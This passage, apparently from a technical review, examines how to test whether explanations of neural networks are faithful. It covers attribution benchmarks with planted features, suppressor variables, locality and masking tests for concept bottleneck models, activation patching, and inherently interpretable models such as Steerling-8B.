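The answer is less exact if the original labels still carry some information. If 80% of photographs keep their labels, for example, a nearly perfect network may use the bird as well as the alteration, and the alteration's share under Shapley values could be anything from 70% upwards.

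Zhou and colleagues applied the same idea to attention. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network, which closely follows Wiegreffe and Pinter's, reached over 97% accuracy. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Over 11 training runs, they received an average of 10.3% of the attention.

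This is better evidence than the low correlations between attention and gradients, because it does not require trusting an attribution method. It still applies only to attention as an explanation of words, since the weights may correctly show which vectors the network used.

Rationale models, which select some words and pass only those to the classifier, did much better in the same task, and nearly all of them selected articles almost optimally. When the researchers made only half of each review's articles informative, some models missed informative articles and selected uninformative ones. These errors were more common in models that had learned to select words by reinforcement learning. A rationale contains the only words the classifier could have used, but the classifier may not have used all of them.

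### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a dataset of 50,500 computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Removing a part does not confuse the network, because removing a wing, for example, reveals the scene behind it instead of leaving a grey square.

In half of the training images, the researchers also removed a random number of the bird's parts, from none to all five, so a bird without wings was a familiar input. They taught the network to treat every species that matched the remaining parts as equally likely.

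To measure how important each part was, Hesse and colleagues removed it and recorded how far the score for the species fell. They compared the resulting ranking with the one implied by each explanation, for 24 combinations of network and method. Converted to ordinary rank correlations, where 0 means no relation, some of the results were:

| Post-hoc method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
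| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

VGG16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer. RISE covers random areas of the image and records how the output responds.

The same test covers built-in explanations. BagNet, which adds up evidence from small image patches, scored 0.52. B-cos, which is designed so that its weights line up with the important parts of the input, scored 0.38. ProtoPNet scored −0.52, so the parts its display marked as important tended to matter less.

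Part of that result may come from the scoring. To compare a set of boxes with a saliency map, Hesse and colleagues had to turn both into a score for each part, and they warn against strict comparisons between different types of explanation. The removal test also treats parts as if they worked separately, so it understates the importance of parts that can substitute for each other.

Counting the bird parts that each patch touches is simpler and avoids the conversion into importance scores. Of 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet displayed in test images, 26.3% touched none of the five parts counted, which exclude the bird's plain body, and 18.5% touched four or five. Only 51% shared a part with the prototype they supposedly resembled. The display would therefore often mislead a reader, but the network did not necessarily use the background, because a grid cell can contain information from elsewhere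 in the picture.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* extends the approach to black-and-white silhouettes of these birds, to time series that trace their outlines, and to tables with three features. Its networks are trained, not set by hand, and it measures importance by changing the input. It tested nine methods, though not all of them on every kind of data. A similarity of 1 means that an explanation distributes importance exactly as the measured changes do:

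| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | not tested | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | not tested |

The gradient's score of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks because the test for tabular data almost matches the definition of a gradient. It measures a feature's importance as the change in output when the feature drops by one hundredth of its range. Integrated Gradients measures a feature's contribution relative to a value of zero, so its lower score may reflect this difference rather than a mistake. Ju and colleagues also found that methods resembling the test had an advantage.

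### Suppressor variables

Even a simple linear model can use a feature that has no relation to the correct answer. In an example from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), there are two inputs:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

The model should recover the signal s from two inputs, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where d is an unrelated disturbance. Since x₁ − x₂ = s, the best weights are 1 and −1. Suppose s is the effect of a disease on a blood reading and d is the patient's normal level. If s = 3 and d = 10, the inputs are 13 and 10. Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero both assign them attributions of 13 and −10. The normal level gets a large attribution, although by itself it carries no information about the disease. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable.

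Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that attribution methods which highlight suppressors are unreliable for most of what people use them for. A doctor who saw the attribution might conclude that the normal level is a sign of disease. Models that are interpretable by design have the same problem, since a short list of weights can include a suppressor. Deletion tests do not expose the problem, because removing x₂ does make the model less accurate.

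Whether the attribution is wrong depends on which ground truth is meant. The data contain no association between x₂ and s, but the model uses x₂. "Use" also has two meanings here, because editing x₂ alone changes the output, while a change in the patient's normal level changes both inputs together and leaves the output the same.

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), Wilming, Budding and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 8 × 8 pixel images. The left side contained the signal, and a disturbance affected both upper corners. LIME, LRP and several other methods highlighted the upper right corner, which had no relation to the label. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, LIME scored only about 0.6, while methods that measured how each pixel varied with the output scored close to 1.

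LIME scored poorly at finding pixels related to the label. It may still have described the classifier correctly, because the classifier could use the upper right corner to cancel the disturbance. A false-alarm rate from this benchmark would therefore not measure how faithful an explanation is to the classifier.

Suppressors could also produce false alarms for concept bottlenecks. Haufe and colleagues mention lighting as a possible suppressor in photographs. A network might compare a wing's brightness with the sky's to decide whether the wing is black or merely in shadow. A faithful map would then highlight the sky as well as the wing, which would lower the concept's localisation score even though the network had judged the concept sensibly.

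### Networks whose mechanism is known

Researchers can avoid guessing what a network has learned by setting its weights by hand. An online guide from DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists linear models, decision trees and small networks with hand-set parameters as suitable test cases. *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023) builds a convolutional image classifier this way. It argues that adjusting the weights manually is simpler than designing training data that would force a network to learn the intended rule.

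Knowing a model's mechanism does not always determine the correct attribution. For instance, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value divide the credit differently even for a function as simple as min(x₁, x₂). *XAI-Units* (2025) defines its correct attributions relative to a baseline, because most attribution methods use one. A method that uses a different baseline could therefore get a low score without being wrong.

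The clearest test is whether a method assigns importance to an input that cannot affect the output. Suppose a hand-built network computes a "black wing" score only from the pixels of the head. A map that highlights the wing is then wrong under any reasonable definition of importance. Such a network would also provide a concept known for certain to be badly grounded, which planted features often do not.

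Larger examples become practical when a compiler translates a written program into a network's weights. *Tracr* (2023) presents transformers compiled this way as a testbed for interpretability. Because the program specifies the intermediate steps as well as the result, a compiled transformer is better suited to testing claims about circuits, such as those of Gao and colleagues, than claims about pixels.

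### Correcting a result for the tool's errors

Error rates from known cases can correct a result for an unknown one. Suppose saliency maps miss the named body part for 30% of a CBM's concepts. Let sensitivity be the share of badly grounded concepts for which the maps miss, and let specificity be the share of well-grounded concepts for which they hit. The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity. The observed misses are a mixture of justified and false alarms:

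observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the formula gives 0.1 / 0.7, or about 14%. Out of 100 concepts, 14 are badly grounded, and the maps miss for 13 of them. The maps also miss for 17 of the 86 well-grounded concepts. More than half of the 30 alarms are therefore false, and the formula does not identify which ones.

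The result is sensitive to the specificity:

| Specificity | True rate, if sensitivity is 0.9 and the observed rate is 30% |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0% |
| 0.80 | 14% |
| 0.90 | 25% |
| 1.00 | 33% |

A small calibration set gives an imprecise estimate of specificity. If the maps hit for 16 out of 20 good concepts, the estimate is 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.56 to 0.94. The true rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 29%. Below a specificity of 0.7, the formula gives a negative number, a sign that the assumed error rates do not fit the case.

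The planted words provide one of the two rates. Networks in the one-word tests relied on the planted word, so ranking any other word first was a false alarm. On BERT, Input×Gradient did this in 71% of the short texts and the gradient in 1%, which gives specificities of 0.29 and 0.99.

Measuring sensitivity requires networks that are known to be badly grounded, and researchers can make them using Zhou and colleagues' random labels. A researcher could assign the label "black wing" at random and put a small mark on the head of every bird that receives it. A network that predicts this label accurately must use the mark, so any attribution map that highlights the wing is wrong.

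### Do error rates carry over to other networks?

These corrections assume that a tool makes errors equally often on the calibration network and on the network in doubt. The planted words show that this assumption can fail badly. A researcher who tested Input×Gradient on the LSTM with one planted word would find no false alarms. On BERT, the method ranks another word first in 71% of the texts. Trusting the LSTM result, the researcher would conclude that BERT usually ignores the planted word, when BERT actually relies on it almost every time.

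Poor results do not reliably carry over from a simple network to a complicated one either. The gradient found only half of the planted words in the LSTM's two-word tests but nearly all of them in BERT's. A failure on a known case disproves the claim that a method always works, but the method may still work on another network.

FunnyBirds shows the same problem for images. Of the four post-hoc methods in the table, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and RISE each ranked first on one of the three networks. Chance differences in training probably do not explain these different rankings. When Hesse and colleagues retrained the networks, the correlations for Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient changed by no more than about 0.06, although the researchers did not repeat this check for Grad-CAM or RISE. KernelSHAP's similarity was 0.60 on tabular data and 0.01 on time series, which shows that changing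 the data can matter as much as changing the network.

Hesse and colleagues are more optimistic and write that their findings "appear to translate well to real data". ProtoPNet supports this to some extent, since its display also did badly in several tests on real photographs. But this agreement is only about whether the display has faults, and the correction formula requires the rate at which it misleads.

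LIME ranked a single planted word first in at least 98% of texts on both networks and all three datasets, but when two words were planted, it found between 59% and 88% of them. A researcher looking for a single decisive word has good reason to trust LIME on similar classifiers. But concepts such as "black wing" probably resemble the harder two-word task, because they depend on both colour and location.

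Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers train a model that is guaranteed to use a known feature and try the attribution method on it before analysing the real model. For a bird CBM, developers would keep the architecture, photographs and training method, and change only the labels and the planted mark. This removes many of the differences between the toy case and the real one.

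A planted feature still differs from a natural one. A watermark is sharp and looks the same in every picture, while a wing changes with the bird's pose and the light. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, SHAP detected watermarks better when they were more visible, even though the networks relied on the faint ones too. Error rates measured with an obvious mark may therefore understate a method's errors on natural features.

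A researcher can allow for this by repeating the dry run with several marks and networks and reporting the range of corrected results. If specificity varied from 0.7 to 1 across those runs and sensitivity stayed at 0.9, the true miss rate behind an observed rate of 30% could be anywhere from zero to 33%.

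## Can interventions replace attribution maps?

If a saliency map for the "black wing" score highlights the wing, then changing the wing should affect the score more than changing another part of the photograph. A researcher can test this without a map:

1. Change the region or internal value that the explanation names, for example by covering the wing, and record how far the score moves.
2. Make a comparable change elsewhere, such as covering an equally large piece of the bird's breast.
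3. Subtract the effect of covering the breast from the effect of covering the wing.

If covering the wing lowers the score by 0.5 and covering the breast lowers it by 0.4, only 0.1 of the fall is specific to the wing. This comparison does not require trust in any attribution method, but it depends on what the researcher changes, what replaces it and how drastic the change is.

### Three measures of locality

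Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that fully determines the concept. A model respects locality if nothing outside this region affects the concept's score. Let g(x)ⱼ be the score for concept j on image x, Lⱼ(x) the local region and k the number of concepts. The paper has three measures:

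- Locality leakage is (1/k) Σⱼ max |g(x′)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|, where the maximum covers every image x′ that matches x inside Lⱼ(x). It finds the most damaging change outside the region.
- Locality intervention uses the same formula, but x′ must be a real image from the dataset in which concept j has the same true value.
- Locality masking blacks out a region. The relevant score is (1/k) Σⱼ |g(M(x, j))ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|, where M(x, j) is the image with concept j's region blacked out. The irrelevant score uses M(x, j′) instead and averages over all concepts j′ whose regions do not overlap with that of j.

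A local model has zero leakage, an irrelevant masking score of zero, and a high relevant masking score. Locality intervention is harder to interpret for photographs because two pictures of black wings differ inside the wing as well as outside it.

Raman and colleagues first tested simple synthetic images in which each location holds either a triangle or a square. The shapes are independent, so a network gains nothing by looking at the neighbouring ones. They also tested CUB and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with concepts such as "bowl". Besides the plain concept bottleneck model (CBM), they tried CEM, which represents each concept by several numbers, and ProbCBM, which represents each concept by a probability distribution:

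| Data and model | Leakage | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, plain CBM | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes, CEM | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Shapes, ProbCBM | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB, plain CBM | not tested | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| COCO, plain CBM | not tested | 0.144 | 0.095 |

The plain CBM's leakage of 1.000 on the shapes means that changes outside the region could push the scores from one extreme to the other, but under masking the model looks almost perfectly local. A local network that receives a black patch must give "square" the same score s, whichever shape the patch covers. If half the shapes are squares, the average change is ½(1 − s) + ½s = 0.5 for any s, which matches the experiment's result.

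Both results can be true of one network. Suppose the "black wing" score is σ(8w − 4 + 0.01s), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, w is 1 if a black wing is visible and 0 if not, and s is the brightness of the sky, normally between 0 and 1. Hiding the wing lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.02, while blacking out a bright sky changes it by about 0.0002. But the definition of leakage puts no limit on pixel values, and a brightness of −800 would also lower the score to 0.02. Extreme values explain only part of the leakage, because Raman and colleagues still found images with modest changes and a leakage near 1 after they added a penalty for large changes.

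The choice of intervention even reverses the ranking of the models. CEM and ProbCBM have less leakage than the plain CBM, and Raman and colleagues recommend such models. But on the same shapes, masking the wrong shape affects these two models nearly as much as masking the right one. (A caption in the paper describes masking as left out for the shapes, although the table lists the results, so these figures deserve some caution.)

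A claim that a model is local should state which changes it covers. Someone worried about attackers needs the worst case, while someone who wants to know what a score means for ordinary photographs needs changes that such photographs could contain. The models look much more local when measured by locality intervention, which uses only real images. It fell to 0.06 on the shapes and 0.14 on CUB and COCO once the training data included half of the available concept combinations.

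On CUB, masking the relevant part moves a concept's score by 0.113, and masking an irrelevant part moves it by 0.107. Both numbers are small partly because the formula averages over all the concepts, most of which are absent from any given bird. Hiding a wing should not raise a "red wing" score that is already near zero. But this averaging does not explain why masking an irrelevant part has almost the same effect as masking the relevant one.

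### Does the mask create the effect?

Alshami and colleagues left such locality measures out of their benchmark because altering an image can introduce artefacts, the same out-of-distribution problem that affects deletion curves. But relying mostly on attribution maps makes the localisation scores depend heavily on the attribution method. Some attribution methods also use unusual images. Integrated Gradients, for example, usually runs the network on blends of the photograph with a black image, which few training photographs resemble.

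Artefacts weaken some conclusions more than others. A black patch on the breast might change the "black wing" score merely because the picture looks strange, so the 0.107 for irrelevant parts could be inflated. But strangeness would usually add to the effect of covering the wing too, so it doesn't explain well why covering the named part changes the score so little.

For tail concepts that the model had predicted with at least 75% confidence, Raman and colleagues masked a growing disc around the tail, up to a radius of 30% of the image's width. Even the largest discs changed these predictions little. A black mask can itself act as evidence for "black tail", but repeating the main CUB test with average pixel values instead of black again showed no clear difference between relevant and irrelevant parts.

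Even if covering the tail has only a small effect, the network might still use the tail when it is visible and infer its colour from the breast when it is not. Changing the tail's colour while leaving it visible would reveal this.

### Changing an attribute instead of hiding it

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach et al., 2025) did this with generated pictures of known species in which one attribute is changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Image generators tend to draw a normal blue jay when given this request, so the researchers generated two pictures in parallel from the same random noise, one of a blue jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. At each step, they averaged the generator's predictions for the two pictures wherever these were similar. They gradually reduced this averaging so that the pictures finished separately, then discarded the second picture.

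Bader and colleagues made 500 pictures for each combination of species and attribute. They used a vision-language model to check for the new attribute and kept the 50 pictures in which it was most confident. Volunteers then inspected samples, and the researchers dropped attributes with an accuracy below 90%. The final set has 38,400 pictures of 33 species.

A well-grounded CBM should detect the new attribute and stop reporting the old one:

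| | New attribute detected | Removed attribute still reported |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM, species-level labels | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| Joint CBM, species-level labels | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| Independent CBM, labels per photograph | 32.8% | 26.4% |
| Joint CBM, labels per photograph | 27.1% | 32.9% |
| CEM, species-level labels | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% |

On real test photographs, the two CBMs in the first rows got about 97% of concepts right. On the altered birds, they predicted the missing attribute more often than the visible one. Training on labels for each photograph reversed this for the independent model and halved the gap for the joint one. This fits Saralajew and colleagues' finding that such labels reduce the tendency to infer every concept from the bird's head.

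Alshami and colleagues ran the same test on their six kinds of CBM. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases and still predicted the removed one in 39% to 50%. Their CEM predicted the removed attribute in 48% of cases, compared with 13% for Bader and colleagues' CEM, so training details seem to matter as much as the type of model.

Both papers describe detection rates below 50% as worse than chance, which is too harsh. Only about a tenth of the concept labels in CUB are positive, so a model that guessed "present" at that rate would detect the new attribute about 10% of the time. The detection rate also means little by itself, and comparing the new attribute with the removed one is more informative. One CBM, trained separately for each concept, detected the new attribute in 0.39% of cases and never reported the removed one, evidently because it answered "absent" almost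 every time.

These pictures are imperfect interventions because the generator redraws the whole bird and may change more than the crown. Volunteers could recognise the intended species in more than half of the pictures for 27 of the 33 species, but in more than 90% for only ten. Bader and colleagues accept these limitations because their main aim is to show attributes in unfamiliar combinations.

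A CBM trained on photographs may also be less accurate on generated pictures, so pictures of unaltered birds from the same generator would be a closer control than real photographs. But a general loss of accuracy would not explain why so many models predict the species' usual attribute nearly half the time. It is more likely that they classify the bird as a blue jay and predict a blue crown on that basis.

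### A map in the right place is not enough

*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* introduces EA-CBM, a CBM whose training separates two easily confused properties: whether the evidence map highlights the named part and whether the concept score depends on that part.

EA-CBM uses a transformer to turn a photograph into a 16 × 16 grid, with a list of 1,024 numbers F(p) in each cell p. Each concept has a list of weights w and a constant b, and its score is an average over the 256 cells:

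z = (1/256) Σₚ (w·F(p) + b)

The values in the sum form the concept's evidence map, and a linear layer predicts the species from the scores. The map shows exactly how much each cell contributes, but not which pixels the information came from, because the transformer mixes information between cells.

During training, EA-CBM uses regions that people have marked for each concept. Two of its objectives concern the map. For the concept "black wing", the first requires features inside the wing region to match that concept's weights better than those for other concepts. The second requires evidence for the concept to be positive inside the region and suppressed outside it.

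The remaining objective concerns the response to an intervention. It replaces the wing with a mixture of blurred image, average colours and noise, then does the same to up to four control regions. These are other parts of similar size, or copies of the wing's outline moved elsewhere on the bird. Let t be the change in the concept score after removing the wing, and u the change after removing a control region, with negative values for a fall. For one control, the penalty is

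ρ(u − t) + ½ρ(−t) + ½ψ(u)

where ρ(a) = ln(1 + e^(0.25 − a)), and ψ(u) is u²/2 for changes smaller than 1 and |u| − ½ for larger ones. The first term rewards a larger fall for the wing than for the control, the middle term rewards any fall for the wing, and the last penalises any change for the control. If removing the wing lowers the score by 2 and removing the control lowers it by 0.1, the penalty is 0.26. If both lower it by 2, the penalty is 1.66.

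*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* reports what happens on CUB with different combinations of these objectives. The localisation score is the share of cases in which a window around the map's brightest point contains the marked part. The removal test counts how often removing the part lowers the concept score more than removing regions of the same shape elsewhere on the bird:

| Extra training objectives | Localisation score | Part matters more than control |
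|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 66.3% |
| Both map objectives | 98.2% | 66.6% |
| Perturbation objective | 23.5% | 95.2% |
| All three | 98.4% | 96.1% |

The map objectives raised the localisation score by 80 points but hardly changed the response to removing the part. The perturbation objective raised that response by 29 points and localisation by only six. All four versions identified the species in about 86% of photographs, so comparing their accuracy would not reveal these differences.

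A localisation score measures where the evidence ends up in the grid, whereas a removal test measures which pixels affect that evidence. The two can differ because the transformer can carry information about the head into the wing cells, or information about the wing into a background cell.

The pattern extends beyond birds. Across six datasets, removing the named region lowered the full model's concept score by an average of 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 to 0.84 without the perturbation objective. Removing control regions lowered the score by at most 0.21 with or without that objective. Adding the perturbation objective to the map objectives made the average fall 9.5 times as large on CUB, but only 1.3 times as large on the computer-generated FunnyBirds.

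These results come from one training run per version, and both measures are lenient. The localisation window covers 16% of the image, and the removal test counts even a tiny difference as a success, so chance alone would give about 50% on that test. EA-CBM was also trained on a similar task, so it may have learned to react to an edited patch over the wing as well as to the wing's appearance. This is less likely because the test fills the removed region with a plain average colour instead of the training mixture. Recolouring the wing, as in SUB, would be a more independent check.

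A removal test can therefore replace an attribution map for showing what a concept score depends on, and it is better evidence. But someone still has to choose the region to remove. Human annotations identified the region here, and where none exist, an attribution map can suggest regions to test.

### Correcting a concept by hand

Researchers can also intervene on values inside a network. CBMs are designed for this, since a person can replace a wrong concept score with the true value and see whether the species prediction improves. This tests the step from concepts to label, but not the step from pixels to concepts. If a "black wing" score comes from the bird's head, setting it to zero affects the species prediction just as it would if the score came from the wing. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* likewise notes that correcting a score does not change the evidence the concept predictor uses.

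Correction can reveal concept leakage, though. Suppose a joint model scores black wings at 0.7 on crows and 0.9 on blackbirds, and its label predictor uses the difference. Overwriting both scores with 1 corrects the concept but removes information the model relied on, so its species predictions may get worse. Alshami and colleagues observe that evaluations often correct every concept at once, which is an idealised case. A person using the model would probably correct only a few.

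Alshami and colleagues also deleted concepts by setting their values to zero, starting with those whose removal most changed the correct species' score. The area under the resulting accuracy curve on CUB was 0.10 for the plain CBM and 0.47 for CEM. The plain CBM's predictions therefore depend on a few concepts, while CEM can lose many and still classify well. Someone who reads only CEM's top few concepts would miss much of what supports its prediction.

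### Copying values between inputs

Researchers can test what an internal value represents by copying it from a model's run on one input into its run on another, which is called activation patching or an interchange intervention. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers store one component's output on that sentence, then run the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored output replacing the component's own. If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are. Because the copied value comes from a real input, it is closer to what the network normally processes than a grey square is.

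*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes how to turn such experiments into a score. Researchers write down a simple causal model of the task and use it to predict the output after each swap. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the prediction. At 100%, the causal model is a faithful explanation, but only "under the set of interventions we perform", a limit that also applies to locality.

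A network often spreads a feature across many units, so researchers may copy only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. If a and b are the activations for two inputs and v is a direction of length one, patching from a into b gives

b + (v·a − v·b)v

Makelov and colleagues showed that this can mislead. In their small example network, an input x produces three hidden values, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and the output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ carries information to the output, because h₁ has no effect on it and h₂ is always zero.

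Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores h₃, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network gives for an input of 5, and the patch works the same way for any other pair of numbers. A researcher would therefore find an interchange accuracy of 100% for a direction that plays no part in the normal computation. The patch works because it uses the difference in h₁ to activate h₂, which is otherwise inactive. Copying h₁ and h₂ in full would expose the problem, because the hidden values would be (5, 0, 1) and the output would stay at 1.

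### Is the misleading patch really an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2, a language model. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For example, "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a bottle of milk to" should end with "Mary". The researchers found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names, in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute very little.

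Wu and colleagues consider this evidence weak because interchange accuracy in those layers was between 0.0% and 4.2%, although GPT-2 completes 91.6% of the sentences correctly. They regard such low values as a failure to find anything, and contrast them with values of about 85% in their own study of another language model. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far the patch shifts the model's preference between the two names. A patch can shift this preference without changing the answer.

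Wu and colleagues also object to the test for illusory directions, which removes the part of a direction that cannot affect the output and checks whether the patch still works. They show that even h₃, the unit that carries the information, fails this test. With inputs of 1 and 5, patching along the trimmed direction raises the output only to 1.8.

But the same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, so it scores higher than h₃ on the test. Wu and colleagues add that the original code rescales the trimmed direction to length one, which they expect to strengthen their objection. But with rescaling, both patches raise the output to the full 5. The test therefore fails to identify the misleading direction in this network, with or without rescaling.

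Wu and colleagues and Makelov and colleagues still disagree about what it means for a network to use a direction. Wu and colleagues think the patch reveals something about the network's structure, because a function such as x − x + x copies its input in two different ways. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer might contain two signals that normally cancel out, but find it implausible that so many layers would.

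The objection of Makelov and colleagues is stronger when the goal is to explain how the network handles real inputs. Every real input to the small network produces hidden values of the form (x, 0, x), so the patched values (3, 2, 1) never occur. Interventions inside a network can therefore have the same out-of-distribution problem as a mask over a photograph, even when the copied value comes from a real input.

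Makelov and colleagues do not reject the method altogether. For the same task, they found another direction that did represent the order of the names, and they confirmed its role with further experiments on the components that write and read it.

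## If an explanation is exact by construction, what is left to check?

Designers of interpretable models have a strong reply to the disputes over attribution and patching. If a model computes its output by adding up the parts of the explanation, anyone can read each part's contribution from the calculation. Koh and colleagues made a version of this claim, writing that the prediction of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) relies on the input "entirely through the bottleneck".

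Suppose a CBM scores crows with the formula

crow = 3 × (black wing) + 2 × (thick beak) − 1

For concept scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the crow score is 2.7 + 1.0 − 1 = 2.7. Setting the "black wing" score to zero must lower the crow score by exactly 2.7. As in the linear bird models, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline would only return the same contributions, 2.7 and 1.0.

This explains how the model gets from concepts to label, but not what the 0.9 stands for. In their position paper, Madsen and colleagues describe the same gap in neural modular networks, which answer a question by running a short program, such as one that finds passages, filters them and picks the largest number. A person can read the program, but each step is a black-box network that may not do what its name suggests.

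### Exact sums over pixels

Some networks extend exact sums to the input itself. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, call an explanation aligned if the model produces it before the prediction and then uses it directly in a simple operation. Their pointwise-interpretable networks (PiNets) compute

y = a + Σ π(x)ᵢ · zᵢ

Here each zᵢ is a feature that a person can interpret, such as a pixel, and a is a constant. A neural network calculates the weights π(x) separately for each input x. The model is a linear formula for any one image, but it can still be complex overall because the weights change between images.

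B-cos networks have a similar form. Each unit multiplies an ordinary weighted sum by a factor that grows as the input lines up with the unit's weights. For a given image this factor is a fixed number, so multiplying through the layers gives one weight per pixel, and the weighted pixels add up to the output. Lobet and Chiaromonte do not count this explanation as aligned, because the formula appears only after someone collapses the layers, whereas a PiNet performs the multiplication as its last step.

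In both designs, a feature can also affect the output through the weights, which the sum does not show. Take a B-cos unit with weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4). The weighted sum is 3 and the cosine of the angle between weights and input is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The exact sum attributes all 1.8 to the first input and nothing to the second. But changing the second input from 4 to 0 raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. This may be one reason B-cos explanations reached a rank correlation of only 0.38 when Hesse and colleagues removed parts of their computer-generated birds.

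PiNets can have the same problem. Lobet and Chiaromonte give the example of a model that outputs 1 if a picture contains both a cat and a litter box, and 0 otherwise. One PiNet could put a weight on the cat that equals 1 only when there is a litter box, and another could put a weight on the litter box that equals 1 only when there is a cat. The two models agree on every picture and both explanations are aligned, but one puts weight only on the cat and the other only on the litter box.

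Lobet and Chiaromonte accept that alignment is not enough, and also want an explanation to capture the relevant signal, avoid relying heavily on context, and suffice for recovering the prediction. To test sufficiency, they multiply the features by their weights and feed the result back into the model. The explanation that credits only the cat would fail this test, because the model outputs 0 for a cat without a litter box. PiNets did about as well as Grad-CAM at finding the relevant pixels, so making the explanation exact did not alone make it better at locating the object.

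### Making removal familiar to the model

Another approach in the position paper is to design models so that faithfulness is easy to measure. Training on masked inputs does this for deletion tests. If a language model regularly sees texts in which a mask token replaces some of the words, masking a word no longer takes the model out of distribution. The importance of word i for an output word y is then

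αᵢ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without word i)

where ℓ is the logit, the score that the model gives y before converting scores to probabilities. If masking "Eiffel" lowers the logit of "Paris" from 6 to 4, the importance of "Eiffel" is 2. As with the covered tail, masking may change little because the model can infer what is missing from the rest of the input.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build this idea into Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model trained to fill in masked words. They work at Guide Labs, which builds such models and offers Steerling-8B to users, so they have an interest in the results. When they then trained the model to follow instructions, they masked words in the user's messages too, so that prompts with words removed would still resemble its training data.

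Instead of computing αᵢ directly, Steerling uses Integrated Gradients, which follows a path from the list of numbers that represents the mask token to the list for the actual word. The model was trained only on the two ends of this path, although Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path as a series of states it was trained on. For example, no training text contains the blend halfway between the mask token and "Eiffel". The input explanations therefore depend on a post-hoc method to which Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies. Masking one word at a time would fit the paper's own definition better, but it needs a separate run of the model for every word.

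*Verifiable Feature Attributions* converts an existing black-box model into one whose attributions researchers can check. The attributions describe the converted model, so anyone who wants to explain the original must also show that the conversion preserved its behaviour.

### Five conditions for Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues do not claim that all of Steerling is understandable. They define inherent interpretability for a particular kind of attribution and a particular set of interventions, and they require five conditions:

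| Condition | Requirement | Support for Steerling's concept explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concepts take part in computing the output | Architecture |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention | Algebra, for edits in the concept layer |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for the intervention | Training, checked by steering tests |
| Interpretation | Each description matches what the concept's variable encodes | A human study and a language-model judge |
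| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a set share of the prediction | A measured share |

The condition of agreement is an inequality:

|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

Δℓ is the change in the logit that the intervention causes, Δ̂ℓ is the change that the explanation predicts, and ξ is the largest error allowed. In the crow formula, removing "black wing" gives −2.7 for both changes, so the condition holds even for ξ = 0.

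Madsen and colleagues group nativeness, agreement and validity under causal faithfulness, which is about what a variable does in the model. They group interpretation and coverage under semantic faithfulness, which is about whether the human description fits the variable and whether the described part of the model matters for the output.

### How the residual makes any sum exact

Just before Steerling scores the possible output words, its concept layer splits the model's internal state h, a long list of numbers, into three parts:

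h = k + u + ε

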